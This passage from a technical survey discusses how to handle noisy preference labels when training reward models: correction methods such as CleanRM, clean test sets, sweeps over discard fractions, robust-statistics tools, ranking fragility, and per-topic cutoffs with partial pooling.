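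Models can also recheck labels. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), which presents a system for ranking search results in online shops, used Claude Opus 5 to recheck 45 preference labels from a panel of other models, and it agreed with 43. The paper calls this a consistency check, not an estimate of accuracy, which seems right because the models may share mistakes. *AltRA-Test* (2026) provides a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. On a set of images with known answers, all 8 model and prompt combinations that passed the test were at least as accurate as the average person. The test isn't suitable when human agreement is very low, so it can't be used on some of the labels a developer most wants to check.

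### Training with a few clean labels

An audit yields clean labels, and a developer can use these for training as well as for counting errors. *CleanRM*, from October 2026, uses them to estimate how likely each noisy label is to be wrong. It works on single responses marked good or bad, not on preference pairs. A small neural network reads each response and predicts two rates: μ, the chance that a good response got a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad response got a "good" one. CleanRM then computes

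recovered label = (*r* − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

where the recorded label *r* is 1 for good and 0 for bad. This is Rogan and Gladen's correction applied to one response at a time.

To train the network, CleanRM matches the noisy responses with clean ones. Each match has a mismatch score, which is low if the two texts are similar and the recovered label is close to the clean one. An algorithm finds the way to match the whole set with the lowest total score, and training adjusts the network's rates to reduce that total. If similar responses are usually good in the clean set but labeled "bad" in the noisy set, the network learns to predict a high μ for them.

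The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For a response labelled good, with μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the loss is 1.29 times the usual loss for "good" minus 0.29 times the loss for "bad". If the estimated rates are right, the effects of the wrong labels cancel on average.

The researchers kept 5% of each training set clean and corrupted the rest. They don't give a count, but HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses, so its clean set would be at most about 1,850. They measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. (It is negative if the model does worse than always guessing the average.)

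| Dataset | No correction | Best rival without clean labels | Best rival with clean labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

CleanRM beat the best rival by 0.013 to 0.052, but several rivals beat CleanRM on mean absolute error. The best rival with clean labels was barely ahead of the best one without them, so having clean labels seems to help less than using them well. A fifth of the clean set, about 1% of the data, was enough to keep *R*² above 0.47 on UltraFeedback, even with 20% of the other labels flipped.

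The test conditions suited the method. The researchers created the errors themselves, with flip rates that depended on another reward model's predictions, so a similar network could plausibly learn the pattern. The clean labels also contained no auditor mistakes. Real auditors would make some, and CleanRM would treat those labels as correct.

### Why the test set must be clean

A developer who compares several discard fractions needs a test set to choose between the resulting models. If a share *t* of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of *t* + *a*(1 − 2*t*). With a quarter of the labels wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score 65% and 70%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap is half as large and harder to detect.

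This may explain why some methods work without clean data for tuning. *LiLAW* (2025), which gives training examples different weights, improved results about as much with a noisy validation set (the data used to tune a method) as with a clean one. In that experiment, half of the image labels had random errors.

Systematic errors are worse, because a model can raise its score by repeating them. When Nahum and colleagues corrected their test labels, DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth place out of nine, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. DeBERTa-v3 had trained on labels from the same datasets and had probably learned some of their mistakes. But the comparison also favours the language models, because the experts rechecked only labels that the committee disputed. If GPT-4's answer matched a wrong label that the committee hadn't disputed, it still counted as correct. A fair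 test set needs rechecks of undisputed labels too.

Filtering the test set along with the training set can raise a model's score without improving the model. In the running example, a model that gets 90% of undisputed pairs and 60% of disputed ones right scores 81% on the full test set, but 90% once the disputed pairs are removed. Letting a reward model rewrite the test labels carries a similar risk. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model contradicted and treated the result as the ground truth. Training on the flipped labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%, so the flips probably fixed more labels than they broke. Still, where the reward model is wrong, a test with these labels would count a model that agrees with it as correct.

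Accuracy on a fixed test can miss damage, as described earlier, and a reward model's own scores are no more reliable. Wu flipped half of the training labels and used the resulting reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses. It was useless for this, according to a second reward model trained on the unflipped labels. Yet the first model's scores for the responses it chose kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased.

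The safest approach is to set aside a random sample before any filtering, have experts relabel all of it blind, and keep it out of training. A sample of 500 pairs is enough to measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 3.5 points. If the developer also uses clean labels to choose the discard fraction, those labels should be a separate set, because the fraction that scores best on them will have done so partly by luck.

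## How is the number chosen when the share of bad labels stays uncertain?

An audit can narrow the plausible share of bad labels without showing whether it is above or below the break-even rate. The developer still has to choose a discard fraction. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary the assumed share or the discard fraction to see whether the result or the decision changes. If neither changes, they don't need to know the exact share.

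### Training at several discard fractions

The most direct test is a *sweep*:

1. Rank the labels by how disputed they are, and fix the discard fractions in advance, say 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 40%.
2. At each fraction, train several models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other chance elements of training.
3. Score every model on the clean test set.
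4. Repeat the training after discarding the same number of labels at random.

The developer then looks for a range of fractions over which the scores hold steady. In the HH-RLHF experiments by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, accuracy was roughly level for fractions between 10% and 30%. Any fraction in such a range will do, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact share of bad labels.

Several seeds are necessary because chance alone can make one fraction look best. Suppose all nine fractions are equally good, but scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one seed per fraction, the highest of the nine scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With five seeds per fraction, the highest average score will be about 0.7 points too high. Even then, a gap of less than 1.2 points between two fractions could easily be due to chance.

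Comparing against random discards shows how much of a change in the scores comes from the ranking. In the invented set of 10,000 labels, with 25% of the disputed ones wrong, discarding the disputed labels is much better than discarding as many at random, but keeping every label is better still. The developer therefore needs to compare against both random discards and the full set. Discarding labels also shortens training if the model makes a fixed number of passes over the data. If random discards raise the scores too, the model was probably training for too long, and a shorter run might help without losing any labels.

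A full sweep of nine fractions, with random controls for eight of them and five seeds for each setting, takes 85 training runs. A developer can do most of these on a small model, but Rahman and colleagues found that tolerance for wrong labels differs between models. It is therefore worth repeating a few runs on the large model, at least with no discarding, at the chosen fraction and at one fraction on either side.

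### The forward search

Statisticians have used similar sweeps for decades. Robust methods, which limit the influence of wrong data points, often have a setting called the *breakdown point*, the share of wrong points they can withstand. A setting near 50% protects strongly but uses good data inefficiently, much as over-discarding does. Cerioli, Riani and colleagues (2017), in *The power of monitoring*, object that analysts usually have to choose this setting before seeing its effects. They recommend *monitoring*, or repeating the analysis over a range of settings and watching how the results change.

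Their interest in monitoring began with the *forward search*, which starts from a small group of data points that fit together well and adds the rest gradually:

1. Fit a model to the current group of *m* points.
2. Measure how far every point in the dataset lies from this fit.
3. Record the distance to the nearest point outside the group.
4. Form a new group from the *m* + 1 nearest points, and repeat until every point is in.

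Outliers enter near the end, and the recorded distance usually jumps when the search reaches them. For example, suppose the nine measurements are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 8.9 and 9.1. Once the first seven are in the group, their mean is 5.04 and their standard deviation is 0.17, so the next point, 8.9, is 22 standard deviations away. Fitting all nine at once would give a mean of 5.92 and a standard deviation of 1.75. Because the outliers inflate the standard deviation, 8.9 would then be only 1.7 standard deviations away and would look ordinary.

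Cerioli and colleagues compare each distance with what clean data would produce, adjusting for the number of times the analyst checks. For methods that trim a fixed number of points, they use monitoring to find the largest number of points they can keep while the fit stays robust. If the fit changes little when anywhere from 10% to 30% of labels are discarded, the same principle favours discarding about 10%.

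In *Monitoring robust regression*, Riani, Cerioli and colleagues (2014) applied monitoring to regression by moving smoothly from a fit with a 50% breakdown point to ordinary least squares, which has no protection against outliers. They report that this can also reveal more than one population in the data. Atkinson, Riani and colleagues (2025) argue in their textbook, *Robust statistics through the monitoring approach*, that fixed methods assume a known amount of contamination, whereas monitoring finds the appropriate level of robustness for each dataset.

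Preference labels are less likely to show a clear jump in the scores. The forward search in Cerioli and colleagues' paper assumes that the good data follow one bell-shaped distribution, but a preference label has only two values. Correct labels on close pairs can also fit a model almost as badly as wrong ones. The scores may therefore change gradually, with no obvious place to cut.

### Regret over a range of error rates

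A developer who can't afford many training runs can compare the options on paper. The *regret* of a decision is how much it loses compared with the best decision for the true error rate. In the 10,000-label example, discarding all the disputed labels leaves the equivalent of 5,925 perfect labels. Keeping them all gives

effective sample size = (9,440 − 6,000*q*)² / 10,000

where *q* is the share of disputed labels that are wrong. Suppose the developer is confident only that *q* is between 10% and 45%. At 10%, keeping everything gives 7,815, so discarding has a regret of 1,890. At 45%, keeping everything gives 4,543, so keeping has a regret of 1,382. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which here means keeping the labels. If the range is 20% to 50%, the rule favours discarding them:

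| Option | Worst regret if 10–45% are wrong | Worst regret if 20–50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 1,382 | 1,777 |
| Discard all disputed | 1,890 | 865 |
| Discard a random half of the disputed | 948 | 1,046 |

Discarding a random half is never the best option when the error rate is known, but it has the smallest worst-case regret of the three options over the wider range. At either end of each range, it loses much less than the worse of the other two.

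Ranking the disputed labels provides a better hedge. Suppose the 1,500 labels that most judges contradict are wrong three times as often as the 1,500 with a single dissenter, whatever the average error rate. Discarding only the most contradicted labels is better than keeping or discarding all the disputed ones at every average error rate from 20% to 50%. At 10%, it falls 675 short of keeping everything, its largest regret in either range. When the error rate is uncertain, improving the ranking may therefore help more than narrowing the range.

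Minimax regret has a serious weakness because it depends only on the two ends of the range. Raising the lower end of the wider range from 10% to 15% reduces the worst regret of discarding everything to 1,368, just below the 1,382 for keeping everything. This reverses the choice between them, even though the most likely error rates haven't changed. The figures also depend on the formula's assumptions. If wrong labels do more harm than the formula predicts, as they seemed to in Cai and Li's DPO simulation, the true regret of keeping them is higher.

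### Putting probabilities on the range

If some error rates are more plausible than others, the developer can give each a probability and choose the option with the highest average effective sample size. Discarding all the disputed labels still gives 5,925 whatever *q* is. Keeping them gives, on average,

(9,440 − 6,000 × mean of *q*)² / 10,000 + 3,600 × variance of *q*

The variance term is small. Even if *q* has a standard deviation of 10 points, the term adds only 36 labels and raises the break-even rate from 29.0% to 29.4%. The rule is therefore roughly to discard the disputed labels if their *average* plausible error rate is above break-even.

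If every rate from 10% to 45% is equally likely, the mean is 27.5%, and keeping everything gives 6,105 on average, which is better than discarding. If instead the probability rises steadily to a peak at 40% and then falls over the same range, the mean is 31.7%, the average from keeping everything drops to 5,707, and discarding is better. Minimax regret would favour keeping in both cases. Discarding a random half is no longer attractive, because in this calculation either keeping everything or discarding everything always has an average at least as high.

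An audit can supply the probabilities. Suppose the developer starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and then finds 30 wrong labels among 100 random disputed ones. By Bayes' rule, the mean of *q* is 31/102, or 30.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Discarding then yields about 116 more effective labels than keeping, on average. Learning the exact error rate would add only about another 115 on average, because the audit already rules out most of the rates at which discarding would be a serious mistake. Further rechecking can therefore improve the decision by at most about 115 effective labels on average.

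Probabilities are harder to justify when the uncertainty comes from assumptions that no audit has tested. The agreement rate in the earlier example was consistent with noise rates from 9% to 27%, depending on how errors arise. A developer can assign probabilities to the possible explanations, but those probabilities would be opinions, and two reasonable developers could reach opposite decisions. It makes sense to try several distributions and report whether the number of discarded labels changes.

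### Would removing a few labels reverse the conclusion?

The decision to discard or keep disputed labels can depend on a few rechecked labels. The audit that found 30 wrong labels in 100 supports discarding, because 30% is above the break-even rate of 29%. Without two of those wrong labels, the share would be 28 in 98, or 28.6%, which would support keeping. In the audits by Nahum and colleagues, removing one of the 36 rechecked labels would reverse the decision for PAWS, while reversing it for BEGIN would require removing 26 of 55.

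These cases are easy because every wrong label has the same effect on the count. In a fitted model, some data points have much more influence than others, and there are too many combinations to try. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that testing every way to drop 4 points from 400 would take more than 33 years at one second per analysis. Their approximation avoids the search:

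1. Give every data point a weight of 1, so that removing a point means setting its weight to 0.
2. Calculate ψ for each point, the rate at which the result changes as that point's weight changes.
3. Estimate the effect of removing a group of points as −Σψ over the group.
4. Sort the points by ψ, and add the most influential to the group until the estimated result crosses the threshold of interest, such as zero.
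5. Rerun the analysis without that group to confirm the reversal.

If the rerun confirms the reversal, the conclusion definitely depends on those points. A small group that would reverse the conclusion may still exist even if the search finds none. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the approximation to gene data, notes that it works best for small groups. This is because the approximation assumes that the effects of removing points add up.

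Broderick and colleagues found that one observation out of 16,500 in a study of small loans in Mexico determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Other economic results held when they removed 5% or even 10% of the data.

Ordinary margins of error do not measure how easily removing labels could reverse a result. Suppose 52% of 10,000 labels favour the shorter answer. That is four standard errors above an even split, so the lead is very unlikely to be chance, but removing 401 of the 5,200 labels in favour would reverse it. With a million labels and the same 52% share, sampling error would be smaller and the lead would be 40 standard errors, but removing about 4% of the labels would still reverse it.

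Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, using the same σ formula as a reward model but with one score per language model. Huang and colleagues looked for a small set of votes whose removal would swap the top two:

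| Ranking | Judges | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, a leading version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Surprising votes like these have a large influence for the same reason that a wrong label has the most effect on a reward model that is already confident. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, rated both votes atypical, but atypical votes aren't necessarily mistakes.

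Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The gap between the leading models probably matters as well. The top two on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, while on MT-bench they were GPT-4 and Claude-v1. MT-bench was also far more stable than Chatbot Arena when a language model did the judging, so expert annotators can't fully explain the difference. Rankings that don't depend on taste can be fragile too, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to swap the top two NBA teams.

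Models trained at neighbouring discard fractions are also likely to be close in quality, so a few test comparisons may decide which fraction scores best in a sweep. A developer can use the influence method to find those comparisons and have experts recheck their labels. Deleting them just because they change the result would be a mistake, because the method selects comparisons by their influence and their labels may be correct.

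The method is hard to apply to training a large model. Broderick and colleagues assume that the result solves a smooth set of equations, so that a small change in a weight produces a small, calculable change in the result. Training a large neural network usually stops before it reaches an exact solution, and a different random seed gives a different model. The method is easier to apply to the scores of finished models.

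### How bad could the errors be?

Removing influential points tests one kind of damage, but bad labels can also be present with the wrong value. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out how far such errors could shift a result. Suppose a share *Q* of the recorded labels favours one answer, and at most a share λ of the labels is bad. If the errors can follow any pattern, the true share lies between

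*Q* − λ and *Q* + λ

If the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the correct label would be, the range is narrower:

(*Q* − λ) / (1 − λ) to *Q* / (1 − λ)

Both ranges lie between 0 and 1. They are the tightest possible without further assumptions, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not narrow them.

Horowitz and Manski use the example of US household incomes in 1989. According to the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, but the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. If those households could have had any income, the true share was between 39.4% and 63.6%. If non-response was unrelated to income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%.

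The same calculation can test a comparison between discard fractions. Say a model trained on filtered labels wins 270 of 500 comparisons (54%) against a model trained on all the labels. If up to 3% of the verdicts are wrong, its true win rate in these comparisons is between 51% and 57%, so it is still ahead. If up to 5% are wrong, the range is 49% to 59%, and it may not be ahead. If errors are equally likely whichever model should have won, the range in the 5% case is 52% to 57%, and the filtered model is still ahead. Sampling error would widen all of these ranges.

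The bounds require an upper limit on the share of bad labels, and a developer may have no firm basis for one. Horowitz and Manski argue that using a single estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because without such a limit nobody can tell how far the estimate might be from the truth. A developer can instead ask how large λ must be before the conclusion fails. In the example, it fails at 4%, or at 8% if errors are equally likely in both directions. An audit of the test labels can show whether that much error is plausible.

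### Training on the labels that fit best

Some training methods choose which labels to discard as they go. *Trimmed-loss training*, which Shen and Sanghavi (2018) analysed in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, requires the developer to fix only the share of labels to keep. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate the loss of every label under the current model, and select the chosen share with the lowest losses.
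2. Retrain the model on the selected labels.

Discarded labels can return in a later round if the new model fits them better. Repeating the rounds matters because the first model has also learned from the bad labels. In a test on handwritten digits with 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 74% after one round and 85% after five.

Shen and Sanghavi proved that for linear models, each round brings the estimate closer to the truth, up to a limit set by ordinary random noise. Their proof requires the developer to keep a smaller share than the share of clean labels, so the discard fraction must exceed the noise rate. In their main experiments, they discarded 5 percentage points more than the true share of bad labels. They also tried 10 and 15 points too many on the digits. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where "systematic" means that all the errors in one class of digit have the same wrong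 label:

| Wrong labels | Discard none | 5 points too many | 10 points too many | 15 points too many | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, systematic | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 20%, systematic | 89.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| 10%, systematic | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| 50%, random | 88.6 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 92.1 |
| 30%, random | 91.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
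| 10%, random | 92.5 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 93.2 |

When 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, even discarding 15 percentage points too many was much better than discarding none. With random errors, discarding labels helped less, and discarding 15 points too many was always worse than discarding none. Shen and Sanghavi describe the method as not very sensitive to a misjudged share, which is fair for an error of 5 or 10 points but less so for 15. They didn't report what happens if the developer discards too few labels.

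Discarding more than the noise rate, as the proof implies one should, may not suit preference data, because the best discard fraction in Zhang and colleagues' noisiest condition was well below the likely noise rate. A high loss is better evidence of a mistake for digits than for a close pair of responses, because digits have clear right answers.

### Robust estimates without the corruption level

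Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) proved in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that, for some statistical problems, not knowing the share of bad data reduces accuracy only a little. They start with any algorithm that takes an assumed maximum share of bad data, β. If the true share is no higher than β, the algorithm's error is at most *f*(β), a known amount that grows with β, so setting β too high loosens the guarantee. If the true share is higher than β, the guarantee no longer holds and the estimate could be wildly wrong.

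Their solution is to run the algorithm for a series of assumed shares and check which estimates are compatible. Suppose a developer wants the average rating of a response on a 100-point scale, and the guaranteed error is 1 point for each percentage point of assumed corruption:

| Assumed maximum share of bad ratings | Estimated average | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 10–90 |
| 20% | 55 | 35–75 |
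| 10% | 62 | 52–72 |
| 5% | 80 | 75–85 |

If at most 5% of the ratings were bad, all four ranges would contain the true average. But the 5% range doesn't overlap the 10% range, so more than 5% must be bad. The procedure selects 10%, the smallest assumed share whose range overlaps the range for every larger share, and reports 62.

Jain and colleagues proved that the error is at most about three times what the developer could have guaranteed by knowing the true share. A variant that finds a point common to all the ranges reduces the factor to two, and no method that uses only these estimates and guarantees can do better. The procedure doesn't estimate the share of bad data. In the example, more than 10% of the ratings could be bad without making the ranges incompatible. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) uses the theorem to show that, for a broad class of problems, learning a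 distribution with a known corruption level is equivalent to learning it with an unknown one.

Some estimators are barely affected by the assumed share, even without this procedure. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of the data and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators performed almost identically across that range, but one got worse when the assumed share was too low. One of the stable methods used the assumed share to decide how many points to remove per round and kept going until a test no longer detected corruption, so a low setting made it remove fewer points per round over more rounds.

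The theorem doesn't carry over directly to large models, mainly because it requires a known error guarantee for every assumed share of bad labels. Statisticians have such guarantees for problems like estimating an average, but nobody has a usable formula for how far a language model trained with DPO will be from the ideal one when 10% of its preference labels are wrong. Without that formula, the developer can't tell whether two models trained at different discard fractions differ by more than they should. Jain and colleagues make claims only about estimating distributions and their parameters, and leave regression and gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, as open problems.

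Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Each assumed share needs its own run, and going from 50% down to 1% by cutting the share by a tenth of its value each time takes about 40 runs. Halving the share each time takes seven runs but gives a looser guarantee.

Preference data poses a more basic difficulty because the amount of genuine disagreement is also unknown. Jain and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail when two quantities are unknown. Suppose a tenth of the values in a dataset are 21 and the rest are 0. The true average is 0 if the 21s are all corrupted and 2.1 if they are all genuine. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can be right in both. Likewise, training at every possible discard fraction would not show whether dissenting labels are mistakes or a real minority preference.

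## What if the share of bad labels differs between topics?

The calculations so far have used one error rate for all disputed labels. But a dispute about whether a program runs is more likely to involve a mistake than a dispute about whether a white lie is acceptable. When error rates differ this much between topics, a single cutoff keeps too many bad labels on some topics and discards too many good ones on others. Separate cutoffs work better, as long as the developer has rechecked enough labels to set them.

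### One cutoff for two topics

In the invented set of 10,000 labels, suppose 500 of the 3,000 disputed labels are about code, and 60% of those are wrong. The other 2,500 are about ethics, and 22% of those are wrong. In both topics, 4% of the undisputed labels are wrong. The pooled error rate of the disputed labels is (300 + 550) / 3,000, or about 28%. This is just below the break-even rate of 29%, so a developer who knew only the pooled rate would keep all the disputed labels.

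| Decision | Labels kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 10,000 | 5,991 |
| Discard all disputed | 7,000 | 5,925 |
| Discard only the disputed code labels | 9,500 | 6,470 |
| Discard only the disputed ethics labels | 7,500 | 5,359 |

Discarding only the disputed code labels is 8% better than keeping every label and 9% better than discarding all the disputed labels. Because 60% of the disputed code labels are wrong, they are less accurate than coin tosses and cancel out some of what the correct labels contribute.

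Making a single cutoff stricter or looser might not produce this solution. If most code disputes have one dissenter and most ethics disputes are evenly split, a filter that discards the most disputed labels first will discard ethics labels before code labels.

These figures assume that the model is learning one shared thing from both topics, such as how much people prefer shorter answers. If it has to learn separate things about code and ethics, each topic needs its own calculation. Suppose each has 5,000 labels in total:

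| Topic | Keep all | Discard all disputed | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,264 | 3,809 | 28% |
| Ethics | 2,738 | 2,116 | 31% |

The best decision is the same as before, but the drawback of using a single cutoff for all topics is easier to see. Discarding all the disputed labels improves the code data by 17% but makes the ethics data 23% worse.

An ordinary audit can reveal the difference if the developer records each label's topic. A random sample of 100 disputed labels would include about 17 on code. If 10 of those are wrong, the 95% interval for code is 36–78%, which is already above break-even.

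### Where a single cutoff removes the most data

Discarding all the disputed labels in this example removes 10% of the code labels and 50% of the ethics labels. Ethics falls from 50% to 36% of the data, so the model has the least data on the topic where people disagree most.

Real datasets have similar differences. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, the workers disagreed on 68% of the offensive posts, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the normal ones. Discarding every disputed post would reduce the offensive share from 28% to 18% and raise the normal share from 41% to 52%.

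Many of those disputes were probably about where to draw the line between "hateful" and "offensive". In 43% of the disputed posts, the workers all saw some harm but split between those two labels. The workers also highlighted the words behind each decision, and Muhumuza and colleagues found that workers who chose different labels highlighted much the same words about as often as workers who chose the same label. This is evidence against careless reading, but a worker who misunderstood the definition of "hateful" might highlight the same words too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell a different threshold from a mistake with three labels per post.

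Narrower topics can differ even more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports that pairs of annotators agreed 56–69% of the time on contested topics such as border control and asylum, and 91–95% of the time on clear-cut ones. The most contested topics had only 10 to 20 items each, so their figures are rough. Each annotator's strictness also varied by topic, so a developer couldn't correct for a strict annotator with one overall adjustment.

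A language model used to check the labels will also tend to dispute the most labels on contentious topics. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four datasets. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves.

Some filters leave the mix of topics almost unchanged. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) removed the 1,161 of its 8,800 questions on which two experts disagreed about responsibility or blame. The share of each of the three kinds of relationship in the questions moved by at most 1.1 percentage points, but the frequencies of the labels changed. A developer can easily make the same before-and-after comparison, and should make it for labels as well as topics.

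Counting prompts as well as pairs can also reveal gaps that barely change the total. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) kept 465 of 481 preference pairs, or 97%. The 16 excluded pairs came from 14 prompts, and 11 of those prompts lost every pair. The paper excluded these pairs because its rules gave no strict preference, not because annotators disagreed, but a dispute filter could also remove every pair for a prompt. If it removed every pair about assisted dying, for example, the total would barely change, but the model would have no training data on that subject.

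### Minority views and the DICES ratings

Filtering removes proportionally more labels from smaller minorities. The three-annotator filter described earlier, which discards any label that the other two annotators contradict, reduces a view held by 45% of annotators to 42% of the remaining labels, a 30% view to 19%, and a 10% view to 2%. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, because larger groups have more influence on the result.

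With only three labels per item, a developer often can't tell that a minority exists. If 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, three random raters will all call it safe about a third of the time. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels per item in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). In the smaller part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. With that many raters, a 30% minority is easy to detect.

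Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, not for dissenting. A developer can apply this kind of check in every topic without removing more labels from contested topics.

The same conversations also have labels from trust and safety experts, who differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If a developer wants to train to the experts' standard, discarding the minority's ratings on the disputed 34% would remove the ratings that match that standard. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so experts and the crowd may well differ less often on ordinary chats.

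DICES isn't much help in setting cutoffs for individual topics. Experts assigned a topic to each of its 350 conversations, so a developer can calculate dispute rates by topic. But some topics have few conversations. For example, only about 7%, or roughly 25, are medical. With over 100 ratings each, they provide a precise measure of opinion on those 25, but much weaker evidence about medical conversations in general.

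A high dispute rate on a topic also doesn't show why people disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a way to investigate this from the labels themselves and applied it to DICES:

1. They compiled a list of 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition", and marked which ones each text contained.
2. For each annotator, they fitted a simple model that predicts "safe" unless the concepts present give enough evidence of harm.
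3. They compared the models to see which concepts led different annotators to say "unsafe".

These simple models predicted the annotator's choice more than 80% of the time when the annotator was a language model. The comparison can suggest that some annotators misread the task, for example by judging the user's question instead of the chatbot's reply. It can also reveal an unclear policy, or different priorities in different demographic groups. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training for misreadings, clearer wording for unclear policies, and deliberation about whose views to include where priorities differ. They admit that unclear policies and differing priorities can be hard to tell apart.

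Experts can also disagree because their values differ. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about the safety of AI in mental health to the different frameworks and norms they applied. If most of a topic's disputes are of this kind, a dispute filter will have low precision there.

### Setting a cutoff for each topic

When the topics share a target, the same standard applies to each, even if their cutoffs differ. A small group of labels is worth keeping if its 1 − 2*e* is more than half the average for the labels already kept. In the example, that average is 0.83 after the developer discards the disputed code labels. Half of that is 0.41, which corresponds to an error rate of about 29%. The cutoffs can differ because the same level of dispute can mean different error rates on different topics. If labels with a single dissenter are wrong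 40% of the time on code and 10% of the time on ethics, the developer should discard them on code and keep them on ethics.

The developer therefore needs to recheck disputed labels from each topic, and some topics will have very few. Suppose auditors recheck five disputed labels about medicine and find three wrong. The estimated error rate is 60%, but it would have been 20% if two fewer labels had been wrong.

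*Partial pooling* deals with this by moving each topic's estimate towards the average of all the topics. The less data a topic has, the further its estimate moves. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to do this for counts, gives

estimate = (wrong labels found + *K* × *m*) / (labels rechecked + *K*)

where *m* is the average error rate across topics and *K* is the number of rechecked labels that this average is worth. If the topics' true error rates have a standard deviation of *s*, then

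*K* = *m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1

With an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, *K* is about 10. The estimates are then:

| Labels rechecked | Wrong | Error rate at face value | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 21% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 57% |

For medicine, the estimate is 40%, and the model gives about an 80% chance that the true rate is above 29%. Discarding is probably the better choice, but a few more rechecks could easily change that. The estimates for topics with 100 rechecks hardly change.

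The result depends on *s*, which the developer has to estimate from the topics. Small samples make the observed rates vary more than the true ones, so the developer has to subtract the extra variation. With only two or three topics, the estimate of *s* is little better than a guess, so it makes sense to try several values. If *s* were 7 points, *K* would be about 42 and the estimate for medicine would be 33%.

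Partial pooling also assumes that, before seeing the rechecks, the developer has no reason to expect a larger share of bad labels in one topic than in another. That is a poor assumption if most of the topics are about ethics and the new one is about database queries. In that case, the developer should pool the new topic with other code topics instead.

### A minimum share for each topic

A cutoff based on the estimated error rates may still remove most of a topic's labels. To protect coverage, the developer can set a minimum share of labels to keep in every topic, say 70%, and retain the least disputed labels where the cutoff would leave fewer. The developer can also set a minimum number of distinct prompts.

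This protection can reduce the effective sample size when many of the disputed labels really are bad. Suppose 40% of the 2,500 disputed ethics labels were wrong instead of 22%. Discarding them all would leave an effective sample size of 2,116 for ethics. A 70% minimum would force the developer to keep 1,000 of them, and if the filter couldn't rank them, the effective sample size would be 1,786. In that case, paying for new ethics labels would be better than keeping bad ones. The formula can't determine the right minimum, because it doesn't measure the harm of having no data on a subject or of losing a group's views.

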